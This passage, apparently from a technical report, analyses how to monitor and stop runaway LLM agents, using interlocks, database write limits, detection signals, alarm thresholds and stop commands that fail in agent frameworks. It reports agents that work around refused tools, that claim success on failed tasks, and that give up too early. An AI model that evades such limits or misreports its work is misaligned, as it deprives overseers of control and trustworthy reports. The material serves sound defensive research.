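| Reactor temperature | 348 K or above | Below 345 K |
| Reactor pressure | 4.00 bar or above | Below 3.80 bar |
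| Liquid in the reflux drum | 10.59 kmol or below | Above 11.1 kmol |

Without the margin, an interlock could switch the heater off at 348 K and on again at 347.9 K, then repeat this for hours. The latch prevents the plant from restarting itself while the original fault remains. Six of the interlocks also stop the whole plant, and the agent cannot reset those.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested agents in 20 scenarios with faults such as failed pumps and leaks. With no agent, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop. They compared ways of checking each action before it reached the plant. The table gives the number of stops out of 20 for two of the language models. The agents in the two columns followed different decision schedules, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

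| Check on the agent's actions | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form only | 9 | 13 |
| A second call to the same model as judge | 11 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 9 |

The judge made both agents worse on this schedule. It approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. This would be expected if the judge shares the agent's mistakes, though Vyas and Mercangöz did not measure that directly. On the other schedule, the judge reduced GPT-5 nano's stops from 7 to 6.

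Two scenarios resemble runaway behaviour. In one, a drum was leaking and the agent lowered the target for its liquid level, so the controller drained the drum faster. The interlock stopped the plant at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. In the other, an agent responded to a blocked gas vent by repeatedly reducing production and changing the pressure target. Each command was within its permitted range, but together the commands upset the balance between the reactor and the rest of the plant. The vent recovered, but the drum later ran low and the interlock stopped the plant at about 237 minutes. In both scenarios, the interlock relied only on the drum's liquid level.

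The results do not measure how much harm the interlocks prevented, because every test included them. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once. They paused the plant while the agent produced each answer, so a slow answer did no damage. They also chose the interlock limits for the simulation instead of deriving them from a formal hazard study. The interlocks read the exact simulated state, which no real sensor can measure.

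An interlock can also act correctly and still fail to protect the plant. Its command to fully open the gas vent changes little if a fault restricts the vent. Similarly, an agent operator's stop command may reach the harness but not a job already running on another computer.

### Limits outside the agent's software

Staff at the Advanced Photon Source, a facility near Chicago that produces intense X-rays for experiments, have used LLM agents to control instruments and analyse data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on this work to advise facilities to treat an agent as a "fallible operator" and never as a safety controller. A prompt can describe a limit, but the model may misinterpret it.

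Du and colleagues recommend placing limits in firmware, the software built into a device, or in the control system that all users share. These limits include how far and how fast a motor may move, how long a sample may be exposed, which combinations of settings are forbidden, and how many commands the agent may send in a given time. If neither place is possible, the developer should put the limits in the tool's fixed code. A request outside the limits should fail closed, meaning the system refuses it before it reaches the hardware. Existing machine protection and the human operator keep final control.

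A separate gateway, a program between the agent's computer and the control system, is arguably the most robust place to restrict what an agent can change. It lets the agent read a named set of values and change only those that its task requires. A new harness, a faulty tool or a script written by the agent cannot remove the restriction, because none of them controls the gateway. The gateway can also log and slow the agent's requests without affecting other users.

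A harness cannot prevent two programs from moving the same instrument at once if one of them runs outside the harness. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a shared lock that only one program can hold. The lock should expire safely if its holder fails, and an operator should be able to revoke it. A program that bypasses the system containing the lock can still send commands, so the lock should be as close to the instrument as possible.

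These recommendations come from people who run agents on expensive equipment, but Du and colleagues do not compare accident rates with and without the measures. The argument for the measures rests mainly on their design, since a firmware limit works the same way whether the command comes from a model error, a programming error or a tired scientist.

### A database limit on the two ledger runs

The ledger's owner can apply the same idea by having the database refuse all writes for a task after the 50th. The database itself counts the writes, compares the count with the limit and refuses any excess, and the agent's account has no permission to change any of these steps.

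Run B reaches 50 writes at the end of round 10, so the database rejects the first write of round 11. Forty of those 50 writes came after the runaway behaviour began.

| Rule | Runaway writes before it acts in run B | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| No new low in open discrepancies for 10 calls | 8 | Harness |
| Control charts | 15 | Harness |
| Database limit of 50 writes | 40 | Database |
| Ceiling of 100 writes | 90 | Harness |

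Two of the harness's rules act sooner, so run B would normally never reach the database limit. The limit matters when the harness fails, because that failure could disable the other three rules together. The wide gap between the two earlier rules and the database limit is deliberate. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise set their alarms to sound before the interlocks act, which gives an operator time to correct the problem without stopping the plant.

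The limit should latch, meaning that once the agent reaches it, the database refuses all further writes for that task. If the database allowed 50 writes an hour instead of 50 for the task, an agent that kept trying could make 1,200 writes in a day. The database must also count writes per task rather than per connection, because otherwise a harness that reconnected after every refusal would give the agent another 50 writes each time.

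Run A never reaches the limit, because the agent writes nothing after the loop begins. To stop run A, a protective system would have to measure something the loop uses up, such as money. At $0.05 a call, a model provider that capped the task at $5 would refuse the 101st call. The harness's own ceiling of 100 calls would stop the run at the same point, but the provider's cap would still work if the harness stopped counting.

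### Where the comparison with a plant fails

The engineers of a chemical plant know which quantities to measure. In *OperAItor*, eleven interlocks cover the plant's defined hazards by monitoring seven quantities, all of them temperatures, pressures or amounts of liquid. There is no such list of quantities for an agent with a web browser, an email account and a command line. Its operator can limit payments, database writes and new servers, but the agent may still do harm through an effect that nobody thought to measure.

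The safe state is also uncertain. Even in a plant, it may not mean stopping everything. In *OperAItor*, the interlock at 4.0 bar turns off the heating but leaves the feed running, because the reaction absorbs heat and the feed helps to keep the reactor cool. For an agent, a refused write is safe if each correction is complete in itself. But if the agent is moving a payment between accounts, refusing the second of two writes can leave the money missing from both. Databases can prevent this by grouping related changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but email and cloud services often have no equivalent. In the DN42 run, stopping the agent would have left its servers running and the bill growing.

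Unlike an overheating reactor, an agent may work around a protective system. If it cannot write through one tool, it may try another. It can do this without intending to evade the limit, because its task is unfinished and it treats the refusal as an obstacle. The database limit therefore protects the ledger only if every write to the ledger passes through it.

Risk calculations based on layers of protection also transfer badly to agents. The Health and Safety Laboratory cautions that layer analysis does not suit complex systems, where failures often depend on one another. It gives the example of an operator who both controls the process and responds when it goes wrong, and so cannot count as two independent layers. The same applies to a person who both directs an agent and approves its actions. Agent operators also usually do not know how often runaway behaviour will occur, and a new version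 of the model could suddenly change the rate.

An operator can make the comparison fit better by giving the agent fewer tools. If the ledger agent can affect the outside world only through one database account, its writes are the main thing to count. The operator can also test in advance what happens when writes are refused, by setting the limit to 3 on a copy of the ledger and letting the agent reach it.

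## Which signals separate runaway runs from long healthy ones

A limit on database writes stops only run B, and a repetition rule stops only run A. These methods reflect different views of what a monitor should measure, and each catches a run with its own signal. A long healthy run, such as an agent correctly moving 10,000 ledger entries to new software, is a harder test. Many signals rise in any long run, so a useful one has to rise more in a runaway run than in a healthy one.

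### Eight signals and who can read them

| Signal | Who can read it | Cost | What it catches | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Anyone who runs the harness | Almost nothing | Repeated calls and cycles, as in run A | Escalation through new calls, as in run B |
| Results | Anyone who runs the harness | Almost nothing | Different calls that keep getting the same reply | Loops in which every reply differs slightly |
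| Environment state | Anyone with read access to the ledger, files or screen | A query or screenshot per check | Work that changes nothing, or makes the count of open problems rise | Tasks whose state nobody can read or rank |
| Resource use | The harness, the model provider and the cloud provider | Almost nothing | Any run that gets long or expensive | Harm done in a few cheap calls |
| External effects | The owner of the database, cloud account or payment system | Little, once someone has set up the count | Growth and accumulation, as in run B | Loops that only read, and effects nobody counts |
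| Text and reasoning | The harness, unless the provider hides the reasoning | Little for a phrase search, a model call for a judge | Remarks about being stuck, and repetition without a purpose | Confident false reports |
| Token probabilities | Operators of their own model, and customers of some providers | Little | Doubtful arguments, or unusually predictable actions | Confident mistakes |
| Internal activations | Only whoever runs the model | Little computing, but a store of healthy runs | Steps unlike those in successful runs | Failures that look normal inside the model |

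Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing each token. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't record them.

If an agent's token probabilities are unavailable, an operator can have a second, open model read the run. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) compares asking that model for a one-word verdict on an action, with a probability attached, with calculating how probable the model finds the agent's own words. The verdict worked best when the action as a whole was visibly right or wrong. For errors in the values of a call's arguments, the verdict barely correlated with accuracy (0.02), while the probability of the agent's words did better (0.41). An operator therefore needs to know roughly where the errors will be to choose between the two methods.

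Token probabilities seem to add little when a monitor judges a whole run. When *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* removed them from its monitor, the AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places.

### Run length as the score to beat

Failing agents often work longer than successful ones, so a count of steps or tokens detects failure fairly well. Any more complex signal should outperform that count. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared signals against this baseline on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent failed 71 of the tasks and claimed success on 64 of those 71.

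The total number of tokens predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802. CURA combines eight signals, including length, unusual timing, surprising changes on the screen and phrases such as "not working". It reached 0.828, but its improvement over token count alone could be due to chance. Token probabilities added nothing beyond length, and a model that judged single screenshots scored 0.497.

These scores are based on finished runs. For monitoring during a run, Kumar and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to keep false alarms within the same limit.

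| Limit on false alarms | CURA | CUSUM on tokens | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% of failures caught | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The extra signals helped at the looser limits but not at the strictest one, which is closest to what an operator would need. They helped most with long, unproductive runs. At the 10% limit, CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on document tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly with a wrong result.

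The agent's reasoning showed signs of failure that its final reports did not. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported that it had finished. Phrases that signalled trouble or a change of approach appeared about seven times as often in failed runs as in successful ones (25.6 against 3.5 per run), although the failed runs were only 2.4 times as long. A monitor could search for such phrases with very little computation. But the phrases depend on the model's language and style, and the search would miss an agent that repeats itself without saying so.

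Only six of the 71 failures reached the limit of 100 steps. Nearly all the others ended because the agent declared itself finished, so the study provides little evidence about agents that never stop.

### When repetition is part of the label

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues at IBM (2025) report much higher scores in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They recorded runs of two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-and-writing assistant. They report 4,275 runs for the first and 894 for the second, though their counts of normal and anomalous runs for the first add up to 4,725. They extracted 16 features from each run, such as the number of tool calls, the tokens used and the time taken.

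XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, learned from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs. It classified 98% of the stock-market test runs and 94% of the other test runs correctly. A method that learned only from normal runs classified 96% and 89% correctly. Between 62% and 64% of the runs were anomalous, so labelling every run anomalous would have been correct about that often.

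The accuracy is high because the number of tool calls nearly determines whether a run was labelled anomalous. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if it contained an error, left the path an expert expected, or contained a cycle, and they counted any repeated use of an agent or tool as a cycle. The number of tool calls and the number of steps were among the most influential features.

This definition also excludes the hard cases. The stock-market system had nine tools, so a normal run could make at most nine tool calls. A healthy round of the ledger agent, with one search and two writes, would count as a failure. A detector trained on these labels learns to separate short runs from longer ones, and its accuracy doesn't measure whether it could tell a runaway from a long healthy run. The failures it missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything.

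### Agents that stop too soon

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) avoids this circularity by labelling each run by its outcome. It uses τ-bench, in which a model plays a customer who asks an agent to change a flight booking or a shop order. A run succeeds if the final database is correct. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs.

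Their main detector needs no examples of failure. It records the model's activations, a list of 4,096 numbers, just before each action, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each number across successful runs. It then measures how far a new step is from those means, in standard deviations. If there were only two numbers, a step that was 2 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1 below on the other would have a distance of √((2² + 1²) ÷ 2), or about 1.6. A run's score is the largest distance among its steps.

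| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance in internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Unusual order of tools | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| A model judge without examples | 0.433 |

Activations separated runaway runs from long healthy ones best, but two details weaken this result. The planned tests compared activations with transcript length and text, but not with the number of steps, which was the best of the signals that are easy to compute. A long run also has more steps that could be unusual, so its highest distance tends to be larger even if the run is healthy. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.679.

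The judge called 99% of the runs failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability it gave to that verdict. The ranking was no better than chance. Some tasks correctly end with no change to the database, so a successful conversation can read like an unsuccessful one. The text signal also depended on which model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs with the same agent, changing that model lowered the signal's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547.

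The low score for cycle detection is weak evidence about how well it catches loops, because few of these agents looped. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the 596 failures and found that only 66 contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent gave up, either stopping or handing the customer to a person while it could still have finished the job. This is nearly the opposite of runaway behaviour. Exact repetition or recurring transitions between tools appeared in 27.2% of failing runs and 14.1% of successful ones, so almost three-quarters of the failures contained no repetition to detect.

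### Agents that finish the work and carry on

The closest match to run A comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026) studied 99 runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, predicted which runs would succeed. Of the 59 failures, 20 had a high probe score throughout, yet the agent never called the tool that ends the task and carried on until its budget ran out. Vicentino calls this "wandering". In nearly all of these runs, the agent had already produced a repair.

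The wandering agents used a narrowing set of tools, for example running a test, viewing a file, and running the test again. Their median tool entropy, a measure of how varied the tool choices are, was 0.41 times that of successful runs. But the wording of their messages kept changing, so a search for repeated text missed the loop.

Vicentino reports a detector that caught 14 of 20 wandering runs (70%), with false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The detector combines tool entropy with a text check that works only after the run has ended. In a post that the forum LessWrong rejected, Vicentino (as caiovicentino) reports that entropy alone caught 55%, with the same false-alarm rate. That rate is based on two of 40 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher.

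Runs by two other models showed the same tendency, with ratios of 0.41 for a Llama model and 0.71 for GPT-5. On MALT, a collection of varied tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, wandering and successful runs had the same entropy. The revised version of *Tool-Entropy Collapse* drops the word "breakthrough" and limits the claim to long coding tasks with many tools.

A follow-up, *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), tested whether activations could give an earlier warning on the same 99 runs. Early in the run, activations predicted wandering with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.688 for tool entropy. The late entropy detector reached 0.888. Activations beat the behavioral signals on agents that gave up but only matched them on agents that wandered, so access to the model's internals may be more useful for some kinds of failure than others.

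Researchers developed tool entropy to detect loops, but on the ledger runs it would miss the loop in run A and catch the escalation in run B. A healthy round of one search and two writes has an entropy of 0.92 bits. In run A, the agent alternates evenly between reading and formatting, which gives 1 bit, slightly more than healthy work. In run B, writes increasingly outnumber the single search, and entropy falls to 0.54 bits in round 8 and 0.34 in round 10. Tool entropy works best when healthy runs use many tools, as those of coding agents do.

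### Planted loops and unfamiliar runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested loop detection more directly by planting faults in live runs. Its CUSUM monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops, depending on the collection of runs. It caught at most 20% of the runs in which the agent received the wrong document, because the agent's behaviour stayed normal.

A model judge missed different failures than the monitor did. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted data, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same collection. This supports using both, although the judge caught only 55% of failures overall.

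Remembering earlier steps helped a monitor more when more steps followed the fault. A monitor with memory caught 9 percentage points more failures than one that examined each step alone when at most 3 steps followed the fault, and 40 points more when 9 or more did. Memory should therefore help detect runaways, which continue for many steps if nobody stops them, but the agent may already have done the harm by the time enough steps have accumulated.

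The study also tried its monitor on runs released with *AgentForesight* (2026), which audits groups of agents while they work. The monitor ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but this did not make it a usable alarm. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random. Most of the failures ended within three steps of going wrong. According to *AgentForesight*, a judge that had learned from complete failed runs also had trouble when it could read only the beginning of a run, often blaming harmless early exploration.

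### Nine real alarms among five hundred

A monitor that detects 90% of runaways and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy runs is already hard to use when 1 run in 100 is a runaway. If only 1 in 1,000 is, the monitor will raise about 9 real alarms and 500 false ones over 10,000 runs, so only 1.8% of alarms are real.

In general, if a share π of runs are runaways, the share of alarms that are real is

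dπ ÷ (dπ + f(1 − π))

where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Naagarajan and Streif applied this formula to a detector that combined activations with two other signals. At a 10% false alarm rate, a quarter of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be real if 1% failed. They recommend using such a detector to choose which runs a person reviews first.

Catching more of the runaways would barely improve the ratio of false alarms to real ones. A monitor that caught all 10 would still raise 500 false alarms. To keep to five false alarms for each runaway it catches, the monitor in the example could raise only 45 false alarms, a rate of 0.45%.

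Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.45% takes about 665 healthy runs without a false alarm. In general, if a monitor raises no false alarms on n healthy runs, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. Kumar and colleagues had 290 successful runs, Naagarajan and Streif had 64, and Vicentino had 40. Even with no false alarms on 290 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%.

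A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose a judge with the rates measured in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reviewed all 509 alarms. It would confirm 55% of the real failures and wrongly confirm 5.2% of the healthy runs, leaving about 5 real alarms and 26 false ones. That list is short enough to read, but it misses half the runaways. This calculation assumes that the judge and the monitor make independent mistakes, and the result would be worse if the same healthy runs triggered both.

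### Alarm floods in refineries

Process plant operators faced more alarms than they could sort through long before LLM agents existed. In 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE investigators found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Many of the alarms were accurate, but the operators couldn't find the important ones in time.

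EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, now guide how plants design their alarms. Under both, about one alarm every 10 minutes is an acceptable average for one operator. ISA-18.2 describes more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood. If the 10,000 agent runs took place in one day, their 509 alarms would average one about every 3 minutes, more than three times the acceptable rate.

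The standards also require each alarm to have a cause, a consequence and a response that the operator has time to carry out. A message that calls for no response belongs in a log. Knight Capital's 97 emails failed this test because nobody had decided what a reader should do about them. An alert reading "Agent 14 has low tool entropy" would also fail unless the operator had a procedure for checking agent 14.

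An average alarm rate can hide a burst of alarms. If a shared database slows down, 200 healthy agents may stall together, and a monitor on each would raise 200 alarms within a minute. Industrial plants handle such cases by grouping alarms with a common cause and suppressing those that follow predictably from a known fault. An agent monitor could similarly raise one alarm about the database, but it should keep the limits on harmful effects active in case one of the 200 agents has a different problem.

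### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

The probability threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much harm a missed runaway and a false alarm would each do. Let p be the probability that the run is a runaway, H the harm an alarm would prevent if it is, and F the harm a false alarm would do. The monitor should raise an alarm when pH > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + H).

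Suppose a false alarm costs $5 of someone's time. In run A, an alarm at call 25 saves 75 calls before the ceiling of 100, worth $3.75, so the monitor should alert a person only if the chance of a runaway exceeds 57%. In run B, an alarm after round 8 prevents 75 wrong entries before the ceiling of 100 writes. Reversing each entry would cost $2, so the alarm saves $150 and the threshold drops to 3.2%. If an alarm could prevent a $50,000 cloud bill, the threshold would be 0.01%.

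Runaways are so rare that reaching even a threshold as low as 3.2% takes strong evidence. With one runaway in 1,000 runs, the signal has to be about 33 times as likely in a runaway as in a healthy run. The alarm with 90% detection and 5% false alarms is only 18 times as likely, so it isn't worth raising for run B, though it would be well worth raising for the cloud bill.

A single threshold for all agents is therefore wasteful. An alarm should require more evidence for an agent that can only read than for one that can pay suppliers or start servers. The formula also assigns the same $5 cost to every false alarm, although a person who has already dismissed 400 alarms that day will probably read the next one less carefully. An operator should limit the number of alarms as well as their expected cost.

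### An experiment to compare the signals

None of these studies has labels for escalation, and in most of them the agents nearly always stop by themselves. A fair comparison needs known runaways and long healthy runs of the same tasks. If one run in 1,000 were a runaway, collecting 200 natural runaways would take about 200,000 runs and cost $1 million at $5 per run.

An easier way is to build the cause into the environment and leave the agent unchanged. Experimenters could make two versions of the ledger from run B, both starting with the same 20 discrepancies. In one, each correction creates an average of 1.5 new discrepancies, so the work usually grows without end. In the other, each correction creates an average of 0.9, so the agent finishes after about 200 corrections on average. Both runs are long and contain many valid writes, and the experimenters know when the trouble began.

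Each runaway loop also needs a similar healthy run for comparison. For example, an agent could repeatedly check a bank transfer that completes after 40 checks, or one whose status page has broken and will show "pending" forever. Until the 40th check, the two runs look the same to any monitor that reads only the run. This pair would therefore show where a monitor needs outside knowledge, such as how long transfers normally take. The healthy set should also include other legitimate repetition that Hou and colleagues list, such as paging through results and reading a continuous data stream.

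Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the monitors ranked a small set of 11 natural failures no better than chance. The experiment should therefore include any natural runaways the researchers can find, reported separately.

Every run would take place on a copy of the ledger and continue to its natural end or to 1,000 calls. The monitors would record when they would have fired, but would not stop the run. Chen and colleagues found that many agents recover from a loop, so stopping runs early would hide false alarms. The researchers could then compare runaway and healthy runs that were both still going at call 60, for instance. A step counter scores exactly 0.5 in that comparison, so a signal that scores higher must carry information that a step limit lacks.

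*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) shows one way to score monitors. It tests them on 100 failed and 200 healthy attempts to train a language model, with thresholds set on separate runs. It reports how early each alarm came, how much computing it saved and how much healthy work it would have discarded. One monitor raised false alarms on 20.5% of the healthy runs. Because the alarms came early, stopping those runs would have discarded about 83% of their budget on average, or 17% of the budget across all the healthy runs. The false alarm rate alone doesn't measure this loss.

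For agents, the score should include harm as well as delay. Suppose one monitor uses the three-in-20 repetition rule and another uses a control chart of writes per round. As a backstop, run A has a ceiling of 100 calls and run B has a ceiling of 100 writes. Each monitor catches one of the two ledger runs.

| Monitor | Calls from onset to alarm | Loss in run A | Loss in run B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
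| Repetition rule | 4, in run A | $0.25 | $180 | $180.25 |
| Control chart | 18, in run B | $4 | $30 | $34 |

The loss in run A is the cost of wasted calls, and the loss in run B is the cost of reversing wrong entries. Schirmer and colleagues average delay over only the runs each monitor caught. The repetition rule has a shorter average delay by that measure, but its total loss is more than five times as high. Counting the harm each missed run has done by the time the ceiling stops it prevents this distortion.

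The experiment would end by repeating everything with a different model and the old thresholds. When *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* moved its monitor from a Qwen model to a Llama model, 75% of healthy runs set off false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the agent's plans, the false alarm rate tripled. A limit of 50 database writes would still mean the same thing after such a change, though a more capable model might exceed it in a healthy run.

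## What should happen when a monitor fires

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. A reminder sent to a healthy agent wastes a few words, while an automatic stop may throw away an hour of good work. People who disagree about how sensitive a monitor should be are often planning different responses to its alarms.

The rule for raising an alarm is pH > (1 − p)F. For a response, the rule becomes pqH > (1 − p)F, where q is the probability that the response ends the runaway and F is the cost of the response to a healthy run. In run B, an alarm after round 8 can prevent $150 of harm. Stopping a healthy run loses the $20 that a reconciled ledger is worth. The other figures are invented.

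| Response | Cost to a healthy run | Chance of ending run B | Worth making if the chance of a runaway exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | $0.05 | 10% | 0.33% |
| Two calls by a stronger model | $0.20 | 50% | 0.27% |
| Automatic stop | $20 | 100% | 11.8% |

The lightweight monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* caught 71% of failures with a 5% limit on false alarms. If a monitor caught runaways at those rates, and one run in 1,000 were a runaway, an alarm would mean a 1.4% chance of a runaway. That justifies a reminder or a brief handover, but not stopping the run.

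### Reminders, blocked calls and fresh starts

The mildest response is to tell the agent that it is repeating itself. This does little harm to a healthy run, although an agent waiting for a bank transfer might give up too soon. A runaway agent may read the message and carry on. Reminders did little in Chen and colleagues' study, but they ended most loops in *RADAgent*. In run B, a message about repetition would be wrong, and it would be more useful to tell the agent that its corrections are creating new discrepancies.

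The harness can also refuse the repeated call. On a healthy run, this may block a status check or a test that would have returned something new. A runaway agent may propose the same call again, as happened with DeLoop's blocker, or switch to another useless one. If the harness stopped the agent in run A from rereading its record, the agent could start reading and formatting the next one instead. Run B has no repeated writes to block.

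Clearing or summarising the conversation gives the agent a fresh start, but a healthy agent loses what it has learned and may redo finished work, such as sending customers the same invoices again. The evidence on whether summaries reduce loops is mixed. A fresh start also can't remove a cause outside the conversation. In run B, the discrepancies are in the ledger, so an agent with no memory of them would find them and start correcting again.

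Developers can combine these measures. AWS describes mature systems that first try rewriting the prompt, substituting another tool or rebuilding the context. If the failure persists, they give a simpler answer or queue the case for human review.

### LoopRoute's two-action handover

Another model may find a way forward that the stuck agent has missed. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, test this idea with a rule called LoopRoute. The default controller is Jev, a fast, cheap model that scores a list of permitted actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. LoopRoute brings in an LLM only when Jev gets stuck:

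1. The router describes the current state by what the agent can observe, such as its location, its possessions and the actions available. It leaves out the history and the step number, which change even in a loop.
2. It counts how often Jev has taken each action in each state.
3. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, the router intercepts the proposal before anything happens.
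4. The LLM chooses up to two actions, and sees the result of one before choosing the next.
5. Jev resumes with a full record of what the LLM did. Another loop triggers another handover.

In one household task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When Jev proposed examining the microwave for the third time in the same state, the LLM opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task at step 34. Without the LLM's help, it had reached the 100-step limit.

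Yu and colleagues used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 100 navigation tasks from MapReader and 100 cooking games from TextWorld, all text simulations. They tested seven LLMs as the helper, as well as two ways of suppressing repeats without an LLM.

| Controller | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, taking its next-best action instead of a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
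| Jev, choosing again with the repeated action removed | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with LoopRoute, average of seven LLMs | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| LLM throughout, average of seven LLMs | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Blocking repeated actions is often not enough, because an agent can stop repeating itself and still fail the task. On MapReader, Jev alone took 5,462 actions that it had already taken at least twice in the same state. Suppression reduced these to about 40, while LoopRoute left 282 but solved many more tasks than suppression did.

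LoopRoute reduced the average cost per task by 71% on ALFWorld, 31% on MapReader and 46% on cooking, compared with using the LLM throughout. It still cost more than Jev alone, at about 2.1 cents per ALFWorld task versus 0.7 cents.

The timing of the LLM's help seems to matter as well as the amount. With random handovers to the LLM for about the same number of actions, success was 74% on MapReader and 75% on cooking, compared with 99% and 86% for LoopRoute with the same LLM. However, the random handovers lasted one action instead of two, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller test, waiting for one more repetition before the handover lowered success from 53 of 60 tasks to 47 and increased requests to the LLM from 833 to 975.

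Cooking was harder because some mistakes are irreversible. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won all 100 games when they had control throughout, but only 83 as helpers under LoopRoute. In all 17 failures for each model, Jev had lost the game through an irreversible action, such as destroying a required ingredient. LoopRoute detects repetition, so it could not catch a single wrong action beforehand, and the LLM could not undo it afterwards.

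With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the helper, games that ran out of steps fell from 43 to 2, but games lost through an irreversible action rose from 3 to 11. An agent that escapes a loop makes more decisions, so it probably has more chances to make such a mistake.

In run A, LoopRoute would intercept the third reading of the record, at call 25, after four wasted calls. In run B it would never act, because every write is new and changes the ledger. On a healthy run that was checking for a bank transfer, each handover would waste up to two LLM actions. The results depend on a large gap in ability between Jev and the helpers, so they do not show whether a handover would rescue an agent that already uses one of the strongest models.

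### Slowing the agent or pausing it for a person

Slowing the agent only delays a healthy run. In run B, a limit of 5 writes an hour would turn accelerating growth into steady growth, so an eight-hour night would add at most 40 writes. That gives a person time to notice, but the harm continues until someone acts. Slowing the agent also doesn't limit costs that build up without further action by the agent, such as those of the DN42 agent's servers.

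A pause holds the run until a person decides whether it should continue. A healthy run may wait all night, and its information may be out of date by morning because other people have changed the ledger. If the run is a runaway, the person may wrongly let the agent continue, or the pause may fail to stop the agent's actions while the person is deciding.

### Stop commands that do not stop everything

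*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether pause and stop commands work in six open-source agent frameworks. The frameworks carry out these commands themselves, so the tests needed no language model. Khan wrote small fixed workflows, issued each command and recorded when each effect happened.

| Command | What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | No guarded action happens before the decision | An action running alongside the pause went ahead in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action |
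| Reject | The rejected action never happens | It had already happened in the same five frameworks |
| Resume | Finished work is not repeated | LangGraph repeated an effect from before the pause, in both its Python and JavaScript versions; three other frameworks did not |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens | In all six frameworks, at least one type of tool finished its work after the cancellation |
| Time out | Nothing happens after the deadline | Late effects occurred in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework; CrewAI reported the timeout only after the effect had happened |

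The approval failure arises because one step of a workflow can run several branches at once. Khan put the approval request on one branch and the action on another. The pause suspended only its own branch, so the action went ahead before anyone could refuse it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the pause went ahead. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval did. A developer can therefore avoid this failure by placing every risky action after the approval.

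Cancellation can also fail because many tools run in a separate thread, a part of the program that works alongside the rest. Cancelling the run may only stop the framework from waiting for the tool, which then finishes its work.

Khan also let four language models choose the tool calls in three tasks prone to the approval failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the guarded action happened during the pause. The rate ranged from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, an older model. These figures are not estimates of how often the failure occurs in normal use. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly made consequential calls one at a time.

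The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a program outside the framework. Before each action, the tool sends SoundGate the name of the run and a key, which is a fixed label for the intended effect. SoundGate holds an action that needs approval until someone approves or rejects it, keeps refusing it after a rejection, and releases each key only once per run. After a cancellation, it refuses everything else from that run, much as a latched limit would. With SoundGate, no guarded action happened during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

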